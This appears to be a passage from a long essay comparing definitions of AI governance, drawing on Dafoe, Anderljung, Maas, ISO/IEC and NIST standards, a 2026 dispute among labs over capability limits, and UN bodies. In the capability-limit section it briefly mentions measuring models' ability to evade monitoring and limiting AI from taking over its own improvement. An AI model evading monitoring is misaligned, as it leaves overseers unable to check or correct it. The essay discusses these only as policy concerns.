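Anderljung tried to illustrate the point with the history of nuclear weapons. Suppose a government gathers its best AI researchers and most of its chips into a secret project to build superintelligence. A historian of the Manhattan Project could explain, for example, how secrecy affected the scientists, how officials kept control of the work, and how rival states responded.

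If there is no such project, and ordinary AI gradually moves income from workers to the owners of capital, the people to ask are labour economists, tax lawyers and competition authorities. Pongo doubted that studying nuclear weapons would help them much. A nuclear bomb is a discrete technology, whereas in this scenario many companies develop many AI systems that interact across the economy.

Anderljung agreed that someone trying to understand the superintelligence project shouldn't start with structural inequality. But he thought both problems could stay under one umbrella term while the field defined sub-fields over time.

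The essay contains a better link between the two problems than nuclear history does. Dafoe describes a problem of "constitution design", which is how the developer of a superintelligence should set up control over it and share the benefits. Experts on inequality would be very useful there, but mostly in helping the project, and only once it has succeeded. Before that, the officials in charge would need to know whether the system was safe to switch on. They would learn more about that from alignment researchers than from experts on inequality, so their work is closest to the technical side.

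Pongo admitted that this kind of criticism is annoying to answer, because a critic can keep naming pairs of topics and demanding to know what connects them. No broad field could pass that test. Medicine, for example, includes both psychiatry and orthopaedic surgery, though psychiatrists are not much use in orthopaedic surgery. The more serious problem is that separating technical from non-technical work doesn't group work by expertise. Some of the strongest overlaps in expertise are between the two kinds of work.

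Uncertainty about priorities, Anderljung's second reason, is a good reason not to specialise too early. But people in 2020 were also unsure whether technical or non-technical problems were more pressing. If uncertainty were enough to justify grouping problems together, the category would have to include alignment too.

### Which work is technical

If AI governance is all non-technical work to make AI go well, its scope depends on what "technical" means. Technical work can mean work that requires programming or mathematics, or work that changes the AI system itself. Under the first meaning, AI governance excludes a forecaster who fits statistical models to the price of computing power but includes a philosopher who writes the principles on which a company trains its model. Under the second, it includes the forecaster but excludes the philosopher.

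The Ilina Program's tracks suggest another meaning, since they sort people partly by what they studied. Under that meaning, a physicist who becomes an arms control diplomat might never count as working in AI governance.

GovAI's winter fellowship is hard to classify under this definition. Its past applied projects include building internal products and automations for an organisation's workflows. This may well involve programming, but it isn't AI safety research, and GovAI offers the fellowship as a route into AI governance. The definition would also make "technical governance" a contradiction in terms, though 80,000 Hours recommends it as a career. In its review, 80,000 Hours advises people to try out different points on a "technical-policy spectrum", which has no natural dividing line between technical and policy work.

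Under the non-technical definition, the limits of AI governance depend on what people decide to call engineering. The institutional definition also has borderline cases, but people can settle them by asking what counts as an institution or a norm, a question that is at least related to governance.

### Recruiters, film-makers and philosophers

Whatever "technical" means, the definition covers a lot of work that few people would call governance. One example is field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people for a field instead of acting on the problem directly. Gertler (2026), in *Building the field of AI safety*, treats it as a career path of its own, with examples that include university groups, career advice and shared office space. Sam Clarke's 2022 overview, *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, arranges governance work on a spectrum from foundational to applied,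 and notes that field-building "doesn't clearly fit".

The non-technical definition also includes public communication. 80,000 Hours covers this work in a separate career review, *AI safety advocacy*, which includes raising awareness and mobilising grassroots movements. A commenter on *A map to navigate AI governance* also considers documentary makers, musicians and popular writers, with Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* as a model, but sees their work as a rather indirect way to influence governance. Under the non-technical definition, writing a good song about the dangers of AI is itself AI governance.

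This definition also covers moral philosophy. Asking whether an AI system could be wronged, or what we owe to future generations, requires no programming and quite possibly helps AI go well, though most people would call it ethics rather than governance.

Most oddly, this definition includes support staff at technical organisations, which also hire people, run events and raise money, as Avital points out. A recruiter who finds engineers for an alignment laboratory does non-technical work to make AI go well, so by this definition she works in AI governance, though the engineers she hires do not.

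Support work seems to belong with whatever it supports. By that rule, a recruiter who hires alignment researchers does alignment work, even though recruiting isn't technical, and a think tank's fundraiser does governance work only if the think tank does. Applying the rule therefore requires a definition that says what governance is, not just that it is non-technical.

Defining AI governance as all non-technical work to make AI go well can make claims about hiring in the field misleading. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports on two surveys in which AI safety organisations found senior managers and operations staff the hardest people to hire. Under this definition, that is a shortage of people in AI governance, and a law student who heard it described that way could easily train for the wrong job.

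Even when AI governance isn't defined as all non-technical work, counts of governance work vary a lot with how broadly people read the term. In the discussion under *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, one commenter judged 34 per cent of a set of LessWrong posts about AI to be clearly relevant to AI governance. Another commenter, who went by the titles and had "policy" in mind, would have counted only 12 to 15 per cent.

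### A label before the categories

Pongo's last point still stands, because people often need a name for something before they understand it. In the 1970s doctors noticed that many patients developed hepatitis after blood transfusions without having either of the two known hepatitis viruses. They called the disease "non-A, non-B hepatitis". The name described the disease only by what it wasn't, but it let researchers collect and compare cases. In 1989 a team identified the hepatitis C virus, which turned out to cause most of the cases, and the old name fell out of use.

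Non-technical work on AI differs in two ways from hepatitis cases that were neither A nor B. First, doctors could test for hepatitis A and B, so they agreed on which patients were left over, but there is no such test for technical work. Second, doctors had good reason to suspect that many of the remaining cases had a common cause, while nobody expects treaties, fundraising and moral philosophy to have one.

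The label was also more useful in 2020 than it is now. Anderljung wanted to keep the non-technical work together until sub-fields emerged, and many of them have. 80,000 Hours had separate reviews for advocacy, field-building, running organisations and technical governance by 2026. Whether work is technical is still a reasonable first question for a student who wants to help, but it is much less useful to a funder, who would have to compare work as different as a draft treaty and a brand strategy.

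## AI governance as influence over what powerful actors do

The influence definition says AI governance is working out what governments, AI companies and other powerful actors should do about AI, and getting them to do it. It starts from the fact that a fairly small number of people make most of the decisions that matter for AI. A think tank's memo to a minister is a central example. Running a student society or writing a song counts only if it eventually changes what somebody powerful does.

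### Anderljung's account of his job

Markus Anderljung, then GovAI's head of policy, told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that his team tries to understand which actions "we want powerful actors or important actors" to take. He mainly had in mind the American and British governments, the European Union and the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. He had spent much of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on how Britain should regulate AI.

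The team advises on which broad kinds of action make sense, but also gives much more specific advice. For example, if a government already plans to do X, the team might suggest "X Prime", a slightly different version. Anderljung thought the field was moving towards the specific kind. Researchers used to ask which of all the possible actions on AI would be useful. Once governments and companies had started to act, researchers could ask what a good version of a planned measure would look like, which is a lot easier to answer.

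Anderljung was describing his team's work rather than defining the whole field, and in 2020 he had called the non-technical definition basically his favourite. The two views are compatible, since someone can believe that AI governance includes fundraising and still spend every day advising governments. But he also said that a growing number of people, himself included, see it as their job to understand what important actors should do to prepare for more advanced AI.

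AISafety.info, an introductory site run by specialists and volunteers, defines AI governance in a similar way. It says AI governance involves efforts to research policy and decision-making questions about AI, and to "inform and influence decision-makers such as corporations, nonprofits, and national governments". Nonprofits can be powerful actors too; OpenAI, for example, began as one.

Anderljung expects bad results if competition alone determines what companies build and release. Developers would keep releasing more capable systems and would often discover their dangerous capabilities only afterwards, so he thinks someone has to intervene. He also thinks the most capable systems will need enormous amounts of computing power, which means that only a handful of well-known organisations can build them. The influence definition's focus on a few actors depends heavily on this second point. If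 anyone with a laptop could build advanced AI, there would be far too many actors to influence.

### Actors, decisions, levers and pathways

Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a companion to his review of definitions, provides a vocabulary for this kind of work. It can be read as a four-step method.

The first step is to identify the key actors, whose decisions strongly affect how advanced AI turns out. Some, such as OpenAI, affect it directly, while others affect it through other actors. For example, the German company Carl Zeiss makes lenses for ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced chips, so Zeiss could affect which models OpenAI can train.

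The second step is to find their key decisions. Maas uses this term only for choices that directly affect whether advanced AI turns out well and that are hard to reverse. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download would be one, because nobody can recall the copies. A decision made years before any crisis can also be key if it closes off options that people will want later.

Each actor has levers, or tools for changing how people develop or use AI. A legislature can require licences, a company's board can keep the authority to pause research, and a judge can extend an existing legal doctrine to AI. The design of a lever matters as much as the choice of one. Anderljung gave the example of a country that regulates any model trained in a data centre on its soil, a rule developers could easily avoid by training elsewhere. If the country instead regulates any model sold on its market, and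 the market is big, most developers will want to comply. They may follow the stricter rules worldwide, because building one model is cheaper than building two.

The last step is to find a pathway, a way for other people to get a key actor to use a lever well. For example, a campaigner without the power to pass a law can brief a legislator. Maas's examples include training courses for judges and pressure from a company's employees. He also cites Ben Garfinkel's advice on how to affect AI's development, which is to become a decision-maker or get close to one, spread good ideas until decision-makers pick them up, or think of good ideas and make them credible.

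Levers and pathways overlap. Maas lists government regulation both as a lever that states hold and as a pathway to developers' decisions, so the same law can be either, depending on whose decision is being considered. This does little harm in practice, but the four terms are better read as parts of a chain in which each actor influences the next than as separate categories.

### How research helps people decide

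Most people in the field will never make a key decision themselves, so they need some account of how their work affects those decisions. Dafoe offered one in his 2020 essay on the impact of AI governance research. He reasoned that somebody will eventually make important decisions about AI, and that this might be a chief executive, a general, a head of state, an activist or a public intellectual. In his account, research does good by building assets in advance that will help those people decide well.

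A written answer to a specific question is one such asset. Dafoe used the term "product model" for the view that research is valuable mainly for its written answers. The model suits research such as work on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone can see beforehand what a successful result would be good for. He thought it suited AI governance research badly, and estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of that research's value lies outside the written product. Research also brings in experts from other subjects, makes the researchers themselves more competent, gives authority to people with thoughtful views, and trains junior researchers and helps them find jobs. For AI safety research, he estimated that the written product accounts for a larger share of the value, though still less than half.

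Dafoe regarded the international control of AI as one of the most important problems in the field, but predicted that any blueprint written many years ahead would almost certainly fail. Nobody can yet describe the situation it would have to fit, including which governments will be strong, what the risks will look like and who will believe in them. People who try to write a blueprint still learn a great deal that they can use when the real situation arrives.

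Dafoe drew the same lesson from the failed attempts to control nuclear weapons after the Second World War, which also persuaded him that experts need trusted access to whoever has power "in the room". But such access can also do harm. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had plenty of access and nearly scuttled the most serious plan for international control, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Dafoe mentions in a footnote that Groves's control of information about the weapons and the world's nuclear supplies also let him help convince American decision-makers, wrongly, that their country would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time. If access and authority make up much of the value of research, it matters a great deal who gets them, because access makes bad advisers more dangerous as well as making good ones more useful.

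The 80 per cent figure is Dafoe's personal judgement. He gave no calculation for it and expected it to change, because the written product matters more once a problem is clear and urgently needs a written solution, such as a constitution for an important new institution. Anderljung described a similar shift in 2023, saying he would happily trade an hour from two years earlier for an hour now, because much of the earlier work was only preparation. By late 2026 AI companies were arguing in public about how to measure and limit the capability of their models. At least on questions like that one, the written product is probably worth more than a fifth of the total today.

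Even in 2020, Dafoe suggested that researchers may build the most expertise and credibility by trying to write good papers. He compared this to government funding of basic science, where officials award grants mainly on the merits of the research, though they justify the budget to the public by pointing to by-products such as trained people and new companies.

### The proposal to limit AI capability

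A recent dispute among AI companies illustrates the whole chain. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to go on building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman wanted AI labs to agree on such limits.

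A limit on capability needs a measure, and they pointed to perplexity. Stanciuc (2026) had reported a week earlier, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested it as a shared metric for such limits. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, averaged over many pieces of text. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss in natural logarithms. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means it is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven or eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum loss. Labs would promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

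In Maas's terms, the key actors are the people who run the leading labs, and their key decision is whether to train a model beyond the threshold. Crossing it is hard to reverse because competitors would probably follow. The lever is a shared limit, similar to a lever Maas listed in 2023, in which developers pause together when their tests find hazardous capabilities. The pathway is public persuasion, helped by Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's loss figures, which companies rarely share.

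Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's idea, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he thought a limit based on loss had three drawbacks. The Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) reported his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Kaplan's first complaint was that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on a measure of general capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

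The measure is also easy to game, because a lab could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. If labs had to restrict only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He suggested also tracking the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

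This is very close to Anderljung's "X Prime". Kaplan took a measure that a powerful actor was already planning and proposed a better version of it.

The courts will partly decide whether the labs may agree on anything of the kind. On 18 September 2026, two months before the proposal, subscribers to AI chatbots had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

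The court is indirectly a key actor because, although it doesn't build AI, its ruling could determine whether the labs have this lever. Maas had anticipated the problem, since one of his pathways to better decisions by the industry is ensuring that competition law allows companies to cooperate on safety.

Constantin describes labs that agree on limits, while Kaplan describes labs that could each adopt common limits individually. This difference in wording may matter because competition law is especially concerned with agreements between rivals.

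### Who governs whom

In this dispute, OpenAI was trying to change what Anthropic and Google do, Anthropic was trying to change the measure OpenAI uses, and the subscribers were asking a court to stop all of them from coordinating. This differs from the usual picture of governance, in which a state makes rules and companies follow them. Amodei was also asking for legislation that would bind his own company. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his principles for AI laws include compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-level access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

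All of this is AI governance under the influence definition, whichever actor has the most power. Under the institutional definition, a common limit becomes part of AI governance once labs accept it as a norm. Until then it is only a proposal, though working on it would still count as an effort to make norms good. The influence definition focuses on the bargaining, which seems right for anyone who wants to affect the outcome, because a limit is much easier to change before everyone has agreed to it.

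The definition is less helpful for judging the result. Downes (2026), in a brief commentary with the same title as OpenAI's article, called the two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Whether he is right depends on who may revise the limits and what happens to a lab that crosses one. If the labs can raise a limit whenever they are about to reach it, the limit barely constrains them, however many companies OpenAI persuades to adopt it. To find this out, we have to examine the institutions as well as who influenced whom.

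### Knowing what to do and whether it worked

The influence definition's main strength is that it is practical. Someone who adopts it has to name an actor, a decision and a change they want. Getting the European Commission to require outside tests before a company releases a model, for example, is easier to act on than improving how society handles AI, because it can be turned into a plan that lists which officials to talk to and by when. A funder can also ask each applicant to name the actor whose decision the project might change, and reject applicants who have no idea.

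It also rightly keeps research and advocacy together. A researcher who doesn't consider who could carry out her proposal may design something that no existing body has the power to do. An advocate who doesn't understand the research may get the wrong rule adopted. If Kaplan's figures are right, a campaign that got every lab to accept a limit on loss alone would have achieved its goal but done little for safety. Skill at influencing one actor doesn't fully transfer to others, though. Someone who knows how to get an amendment through the European Parliament might be quite useless at persuading the board of an AI company.

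In principle, an attempt to influence an actor succeeds if the actor does what you wanted and wouldn't have done it otherwise. Sometimes people can observe this. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" when he published Anthropic's loss curve, so OpenAI's disclosure clearly influenced Anthropic's. It was a small success, because publishing a curve is a far lesser sacrifice for a company than holding back a model. Usually the evidence is weaker. For example, ministers seldom say whose memo persuaded them, and several groups may have sent them similar ones.

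Dafoe's model makes the test even harder to apply. If most of the value of research lies in expertise and trust that will be useful at some unpredictable moment, years may pass before anyone can point to a changed decision. A funder who required results every year would favour small changes to existing plans and probably cut the work Dafoe considers most valuable. So the definition is clearest for late-stage, "X Prime" advice and much less clear for work that prepares people for decisions nobody has yet foreseen.

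Another drawback is that this definition, like the non-technical one, covers only work and leaves out the AI Act itself. That is awkward for a scholar who wants to study the laws but hardly matters to someone choosing a career.

### Insiders

A method that starts with a list of powerful people tends to favour those who already know them. Anderljung said in the interview that many people who do this kind of work had been at AI companies. His paper on regulating the most capable models had 26 authors, including employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies whose models the rules would cover. There is good reason to ask these people for help, because they understand the technology better than almost anyone, but doing so can also lead to regulatory capture.

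Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over its own regulation and shapes it in its own interest. As Anderljung explained it, officials need advice from people who understand the industry, and most of those people work in it. Their advice may lead to rules that are easy for their own companies to meet and harder for competitors. Officials may also hire people from the companies, who bring the companies' views with them.

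Anderljung takes regulatory capture seriously but thinks people exaggerate it. Large companies often benefit from regulation because they can afford to comply with it, but that doesn't make the regulation bad. Critics would need to show that an industry has distorted the rules so much that society would be better off without them, which is much harder to show. When capture does happen, people can notice and respond. For instance, some of the American boards that set electricity prices filled up with people from the industry, and in a few cases reformers changed or dissolved them. He recommended waiting periods before officials move to the companies they regulated, a more open process with more outside participants, and a role for liability law, because it is harder to capture a whole court system than a single regulator.

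These all seem like good ideas, but the influence definition gives no particular reason to adopt them. A waiting period, for example, deliberately reduces the influence of some very well-informed people, so someone who only wanted to get good advice to officials quickly might oppose it. The case for a waiting period depends on a view about who ought to have influence, which the definition doesn't provide.

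### Legitimacy and lobbying for any end

Anderljung spoke of the actions that "we" want powerful actors to take, which raises the question of who "we" are. If a researcher privately persuades a minister to adopt a safety rule by decree, knowing that parliament would have voted it down, she has done her job well by the influence definition. Under Dafoe's institutional definition, it also matters whether the decision was legitimate and inclusive, and by that standard it looks bad even if the rule is sensible.

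The aim of making AI turn out well might rule out going around parliament, but that depends on what "well" means. Maas defines key decisions by their effect on beneficial outcomes, and admits in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that this idea is "often undertheorized". He mentions that the standard could come from moral philosophy, from a theory of how to combine many people's preferences, or from a legitimate process such as a democratic one. These standards could lead to very different judgments of the minister's decree.

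A related difficulty is that people can influence powerful actors for any purpose. A salesman who persuades a health ministry to buy his company's diagnostic chatbot has worked out what he thinks a powerful actor should do about AI and got the ministry to do it, but hardly anyone would call this AI governance. A lobbyist who gets a legislature to drop a safety bill is a harder case. Preventing rules can take as much skill as making them, and one of Maas's historical examples is the long American diplomatic effort to stop other countries from agreeing on new limits on space weapons.

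The obvious fix is to require that the person is trying to make AI go well. This excludes the salesman if he cares only about his commission, but not the lobbyist, who may sincerely believe that the bill would do more harm than good. It also makes the definition depend on motives, which outsiders can't easily check. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that the companies talk about slowing down for commercial reasons, because a race that costs billions "may not be the best sales pitch". Anderljung, speaking three years earlier about companies that asked for regulation, thought that at least some of their leaders believed what they were saying. Under this definition, we would have to settle that disagreement before we could tell whether Altman and Brockman's article was AI governance, which would be strange.

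It seems more sensible to count both sides of a dispute over AI rules as participants in governance, and then argue about which side is right. The antitrust plaintiffs would also count, whether they were defending competition or just hoping for a payment. But the definition then loses part of its appeal, because a funder who wants to make AI safer can't rely on it alone to decide whom to support. It would include people working against that goal, so she would need a further standard for choosing among them.

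### Publics, courts and the press

Defenders of the influence definition can answer the charge of elitism by pointing out that ordinary people also have influence. Maas includes courts, campaign groups, newspapers and the film industry among the potential key actors. Their means of influence include strikes, boycotts, class actions and investigative journalism. Jade Leung's model of useful research, which Maas also summarises, includes everyone who shapes the legislative and market environments where developers work, so it covers voters and customers.

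Some past cases give this answer some support. Maas cites research on how activists helped bring about a de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops in Europe in the late 1990s. He also mentions that a *Mission: Impossible* film deepened President Biden's concerns about AI before he signed an executive order on it in 2023. A commenter on *A map to navigate AI governance* mentions the footballer Marcus Rashford, who campaigned for free school meals in Britain during the pandemic, but is unsure how well this kind of influence would work for AI.

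Anderljung also expected consumers to have only limited influence. He thought parents might care about news reports that a chatbot on Snapchat had given dangerous advice to a supposed 15-year-old, and that companies would take some notice of the parents. But he guessed that consumer pressure would not be enough to make companies accept thorough outside scrutiny, which is one reason he wanted regulation.

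So the definition doesn't have to cover only elites. However, the more actors it includes, the less it helps anyone decide whom to approach, and it helps very little if it includes every voter and film-maker. It also still defines governance in terms of actors, so it doesn't fit well with harms that no single actor causes.

A deeper problem is that the public is on the list because of its influence. Maas defines key actors as those whose decisions strongly affect how AI turns out. This excludes people who will live with the results but can't affect them, such as workers in a poor country that neither builds AI nor buys much of it. A strategist could reasonably leave them out of her plan, but someone asking how the world ought to make decisions about AI would have to include them.

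## How companies, standards bodies and governments define AI governance

The definitions discussed so far come mainly from researchers who worry about advanced AI. Someone who handles AI as part of an ordinary job probably means something narrower by "AI governance". A compliance officer at a bank would describe the bank's procedures for approving AI systems and checking on them afterwards (the organisational definition). A civil servant in a technology ministry would more likely mention laws, national guidelines and talks with other countries (the public-rules definition).

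### An organisation's system for its own AI

Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) at the University of Turku in Finland wrote *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* to help organisations turn ethical principles into everyday procedures. They define AI governance within an organisation as "a system of rules, practices, processes, and technological tools" that keeps the organisation's use of AI in line with its strategies, objectives and values, with the law, and with the ethical AI principles it follows.

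A bank that uses an AI system to decide on loan applications may have a rule that a person must review each case before the applicant is refused. The practice is how loan officers actually carry out that review, which may be more hurried than the rule suggests. A process might be retesting the model every three months, and a tool might be software that compares refusal rates for men and women. These parts form a system only if they work together. They would not if the software found that the model refuses too many women but nobody with the power to change the model saw the result.

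The definition includes tools, so the comparison software itself is part of AI governance. Dafoe's list of policies, norms, laws and institutions would cover only the bank's policy of running the software.

"Use" here covers an AI system's whole life, from the first idea to its retirement, so the definition also applies to companies that build models for others to use. But it covers only the organisation's own AI, not what competitors do or what the law ought to be.

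The rest of the definition is about aims. The legal aim treats the law, including the AI Act, as an external requirement. The ethical aim is weaker than it looks, because the bank has to follow only the principles it has adopted, and these may not include fairness. Still, adding law and ethics improved on an earlier definition for businesses, which covered only strategies and objectives. The aims can also conflict. A slower review might treat applicants more fairly but lose customers, and the definition doesn't rank the aims.

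The Turku team treats AI governance as part of corporate governance and information technology (IT) governance, with some overlap with data governance. For example, data governance covers how a bank stores applicants' income records, while AI governance covers whether the bank's model judges those applicants well. The team thought AI governance might eventually become an ordinary part of IT governance. That is a reasonable guess for a bank, but some people also use the term for arms control, which falls outside IT governance.

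### Boards, managers and risk teams

Standards bodies divide AI governance among people at different levels of an organisation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write voluntary technical standards. One of them, ISO/IEC 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), is for boards of directors and other governing bodies. Under this standard, the board sets the organisation's purpose, approves its strategy and decides how much risk from AI it will accept. Managers then choose particular systems within those limits. The board remains accountable for everything the organisation does and can't delegate that accountability, so a bank's directors can't blame a loan model or the firm that sold it to them.

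The standard gives an example of why a board's existing controls may stop working once AI takes over from staff. A human clerk who hears "defer credit repayment until after the holidays" knows what to do, but in 2022 the instruction was too vague for an AI system to carry out correctly. Today's language models would probably handle it, but directors still can't assume that software will infer what an instruction leaves out the way an experienced employee would.

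ISO/IEC 42001, which India adopted without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), focuses on what managers must do. Top management has to establish an AI policy, provide the necessary resources, and make someone responsible for meeting the standard and reporting back. In a bank, that person may well be the compliance officer.

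The organisation then works through a series of steps:

1. It sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. It assesses what could go wrong for itself, for individuals and for societies, and how likely that is.
3. It chooses controls, meaning measures that change the risk, and compares them with a reference list in the standard. It has to justify in writing any control on the list that it leaves out.
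4. It gets the designated managers to approve the plan and to accept whatever risk remains.

The organization must also have a process for assessing how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies, and must document the result. Most practitioners would call all of this AI governance, although strictly speaking most of it is management, since ISO and IEC distinguish a governing body from top management.

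The American standards agency NIST instead treats governing as one of four core functions in its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), alongside mapping, measuring and managing. Mapping means working out what a system is for and whom it could affect, measuring means testing it, and managing means acting on the results. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), governing applies throughout the other three. Its six categories are policies, accountability, workforce diversity, a culture that takes risk seriously, engagement with outsiders, and risks from suppliers. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, and teams document the risks of the AI systems they build or use.

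The bank's comparison of refusal rates therefore belongs mainly to the "measure" function in NIST's framework, which treats governance as a separate function within risk management. Mäntymäki and colleagues would call the comparison governance. A bank reporting its spending on "AI governance" could thus give quite different figures depending on which document it follows.

Governments also influence what these documents contain. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, which NIST is now revising. One of the six categories in the framework's "govern" function is largely about diversity, equity and inclusion, so the revision could change that function substantially. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant to it.

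### Duties that an auditor can check

The best argument for the organisational definition is that it leads to duties that belong to particular people and that others can check. An auditor can ask for a bank's AI policy, its latest impact assessment and the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk. If the bank can't produce the assessment, the auditor can identify that specific failure without a theory of what makes AI go well. It would be hard to audit whether the bank is helping humanity through the transition to advanced AI.

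ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, and organisations can also seek certification from an outside body. To be certified, they must meet the standard's main requirements, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. A small charity and a large bank can both use the standard, even if their countries have not passed an AI law.

Internal procedures can also catch problems that outsiders would miss. If an update makes the loan model refuse almost everyone from one district, the bank's own monitoring could find the problem within days, while a regulator may hear about it only months later, once enough people have complained. A law against such discrimination depends on people inside the bank who notice it and have the authority to switch the model off.

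The definition also groups together work that requires similar expertise. Risk managers, auditors, data specialists and in-house lawyers can judge much of one another's work, and they often sit on the same committees. The definition leaves out the AI Act and every treaty, so it is a poor definition of AI governance as a whole, but a compliance officer doesn't need one that broad.

### Whose objectives

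An organisation can do everything these documents require and still harm the public. Suppose a debt-collection agency uses AI to identify people who will pay if its messages frighten them enough. Its AI governance may still be excellent by the Turku definition, because the messages serve its objective of recovering as much money as possible, its lawyers have confirmed that they are legal, and its only ethical principle is to protect personal data.

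ISO/IEC 42001 would go further and require the agency to assess the effects on the debtors, who count as "interested parties" because its decisions affect them. But the agency decides which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements to address. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its managers accept the risk that remains. It does not have to publish anything about the debtors, since sharing the results of an impact assessment with others is optional.

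NIST's framework also gives organisations discretion. Developers should consult affected communities when assessing their measurements, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates a lot of risk may consult very little. The accompanying playbook includes a question about policies for keeping an AI system's use consistent with the entity's own "stated values and principles", which a debt collector with undemanding values could answer easily.

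Defenders of the standards can reply that written records help outsiders even when the organisation has selfish aims. If the agency documents that its messages push people into hardship and sends them anyway, a court or regulator may later use the document as evidence. This is probably true, and it is a good reason to require impact assessments. But the records help outsiders only if someone outside the organisation has the power to demand them, and the organisational definition doesn't include anyone with that power.

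Another reply is to let more people take part in governing the organisation. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, define corporate governance as how corporations are "managed, operated, regulated, and financed". They discuss nine types of actor. Managers, workers and investors act from inside the corporation, while partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments act from outside.

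Google took part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to classify the content of drone video, until 2018. Its management withdrew after workers protested and the media covered the story. In 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped providing facial recognition to law enforcement agencies after pressure from nonprofits, the public and governments. In both cases, people outside the companies' boards influenced the decision.

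Cihon, Schuett and Baum also reject the view that a corporation should aim only to maximise its shareholders' profits. They don't choose among accounts of the public interest, which could be based on costs and benefits, voters' preferences or fundamental rights. They supported their claim that corporations matter so much with a figure suggesting that corporate researchers publish more AI papers than academics. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, later corrected this because academics publish substantially more. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument much, because companies build and sell the systems regardless of who writes the papers.

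The wider account would include the debtors' newspaper, their member of parliament and perhaps some of the agency's own staff. It loses some of the narrow account's appeal, because nobody can audit whether the press is doing its part in a company's AI governance. It also focuses on people who can affect the corporation. It includes those who are affected but can't act, such as future generations, only as part of the public interest, much as a strategist's list of key actors would leave them out.

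In an open letter quoted by the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, AI workers and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this", and complained that confidentiality agreements kept employees from raising concerns in public. Ferreras concludes that workers need a real voice inside the companies. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) want AI governance to include ways for the public to challenge what others decide is in the public interest.

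All these proposals share the premise that an organisation shouldn't be the only judge of its own aims. The organisational definition is still useful, because the agency needs someone who is responsible for its AI.

### What governments and the United Nations mean by the term

Governments and international bodies seldom formally define AI governance, so readers have to infer what they mean from the tasks they list under that heading. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, described a "global governance deficit" in AI. It said that existing norms and institutions were a patchwork, that compliance often depended on goodwill, and that the world could not leave the technology "to the whims of markets alone".

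The advisory body counted guides and principles from companies, as well as from governments, among the documents on AI governance. But almost all the remedies it proposed were public institutions or forums, including an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. It wanted them to be based on the UN Charter and international human rights law.

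The General Assembly then created two of these, on narrower terms. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a scientific panel of 40 members, which produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. It also provides for an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet for up to two days. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year and had suggested using them to share reports of serious AI incidents. The resolution doesn't mention sharing such reports.

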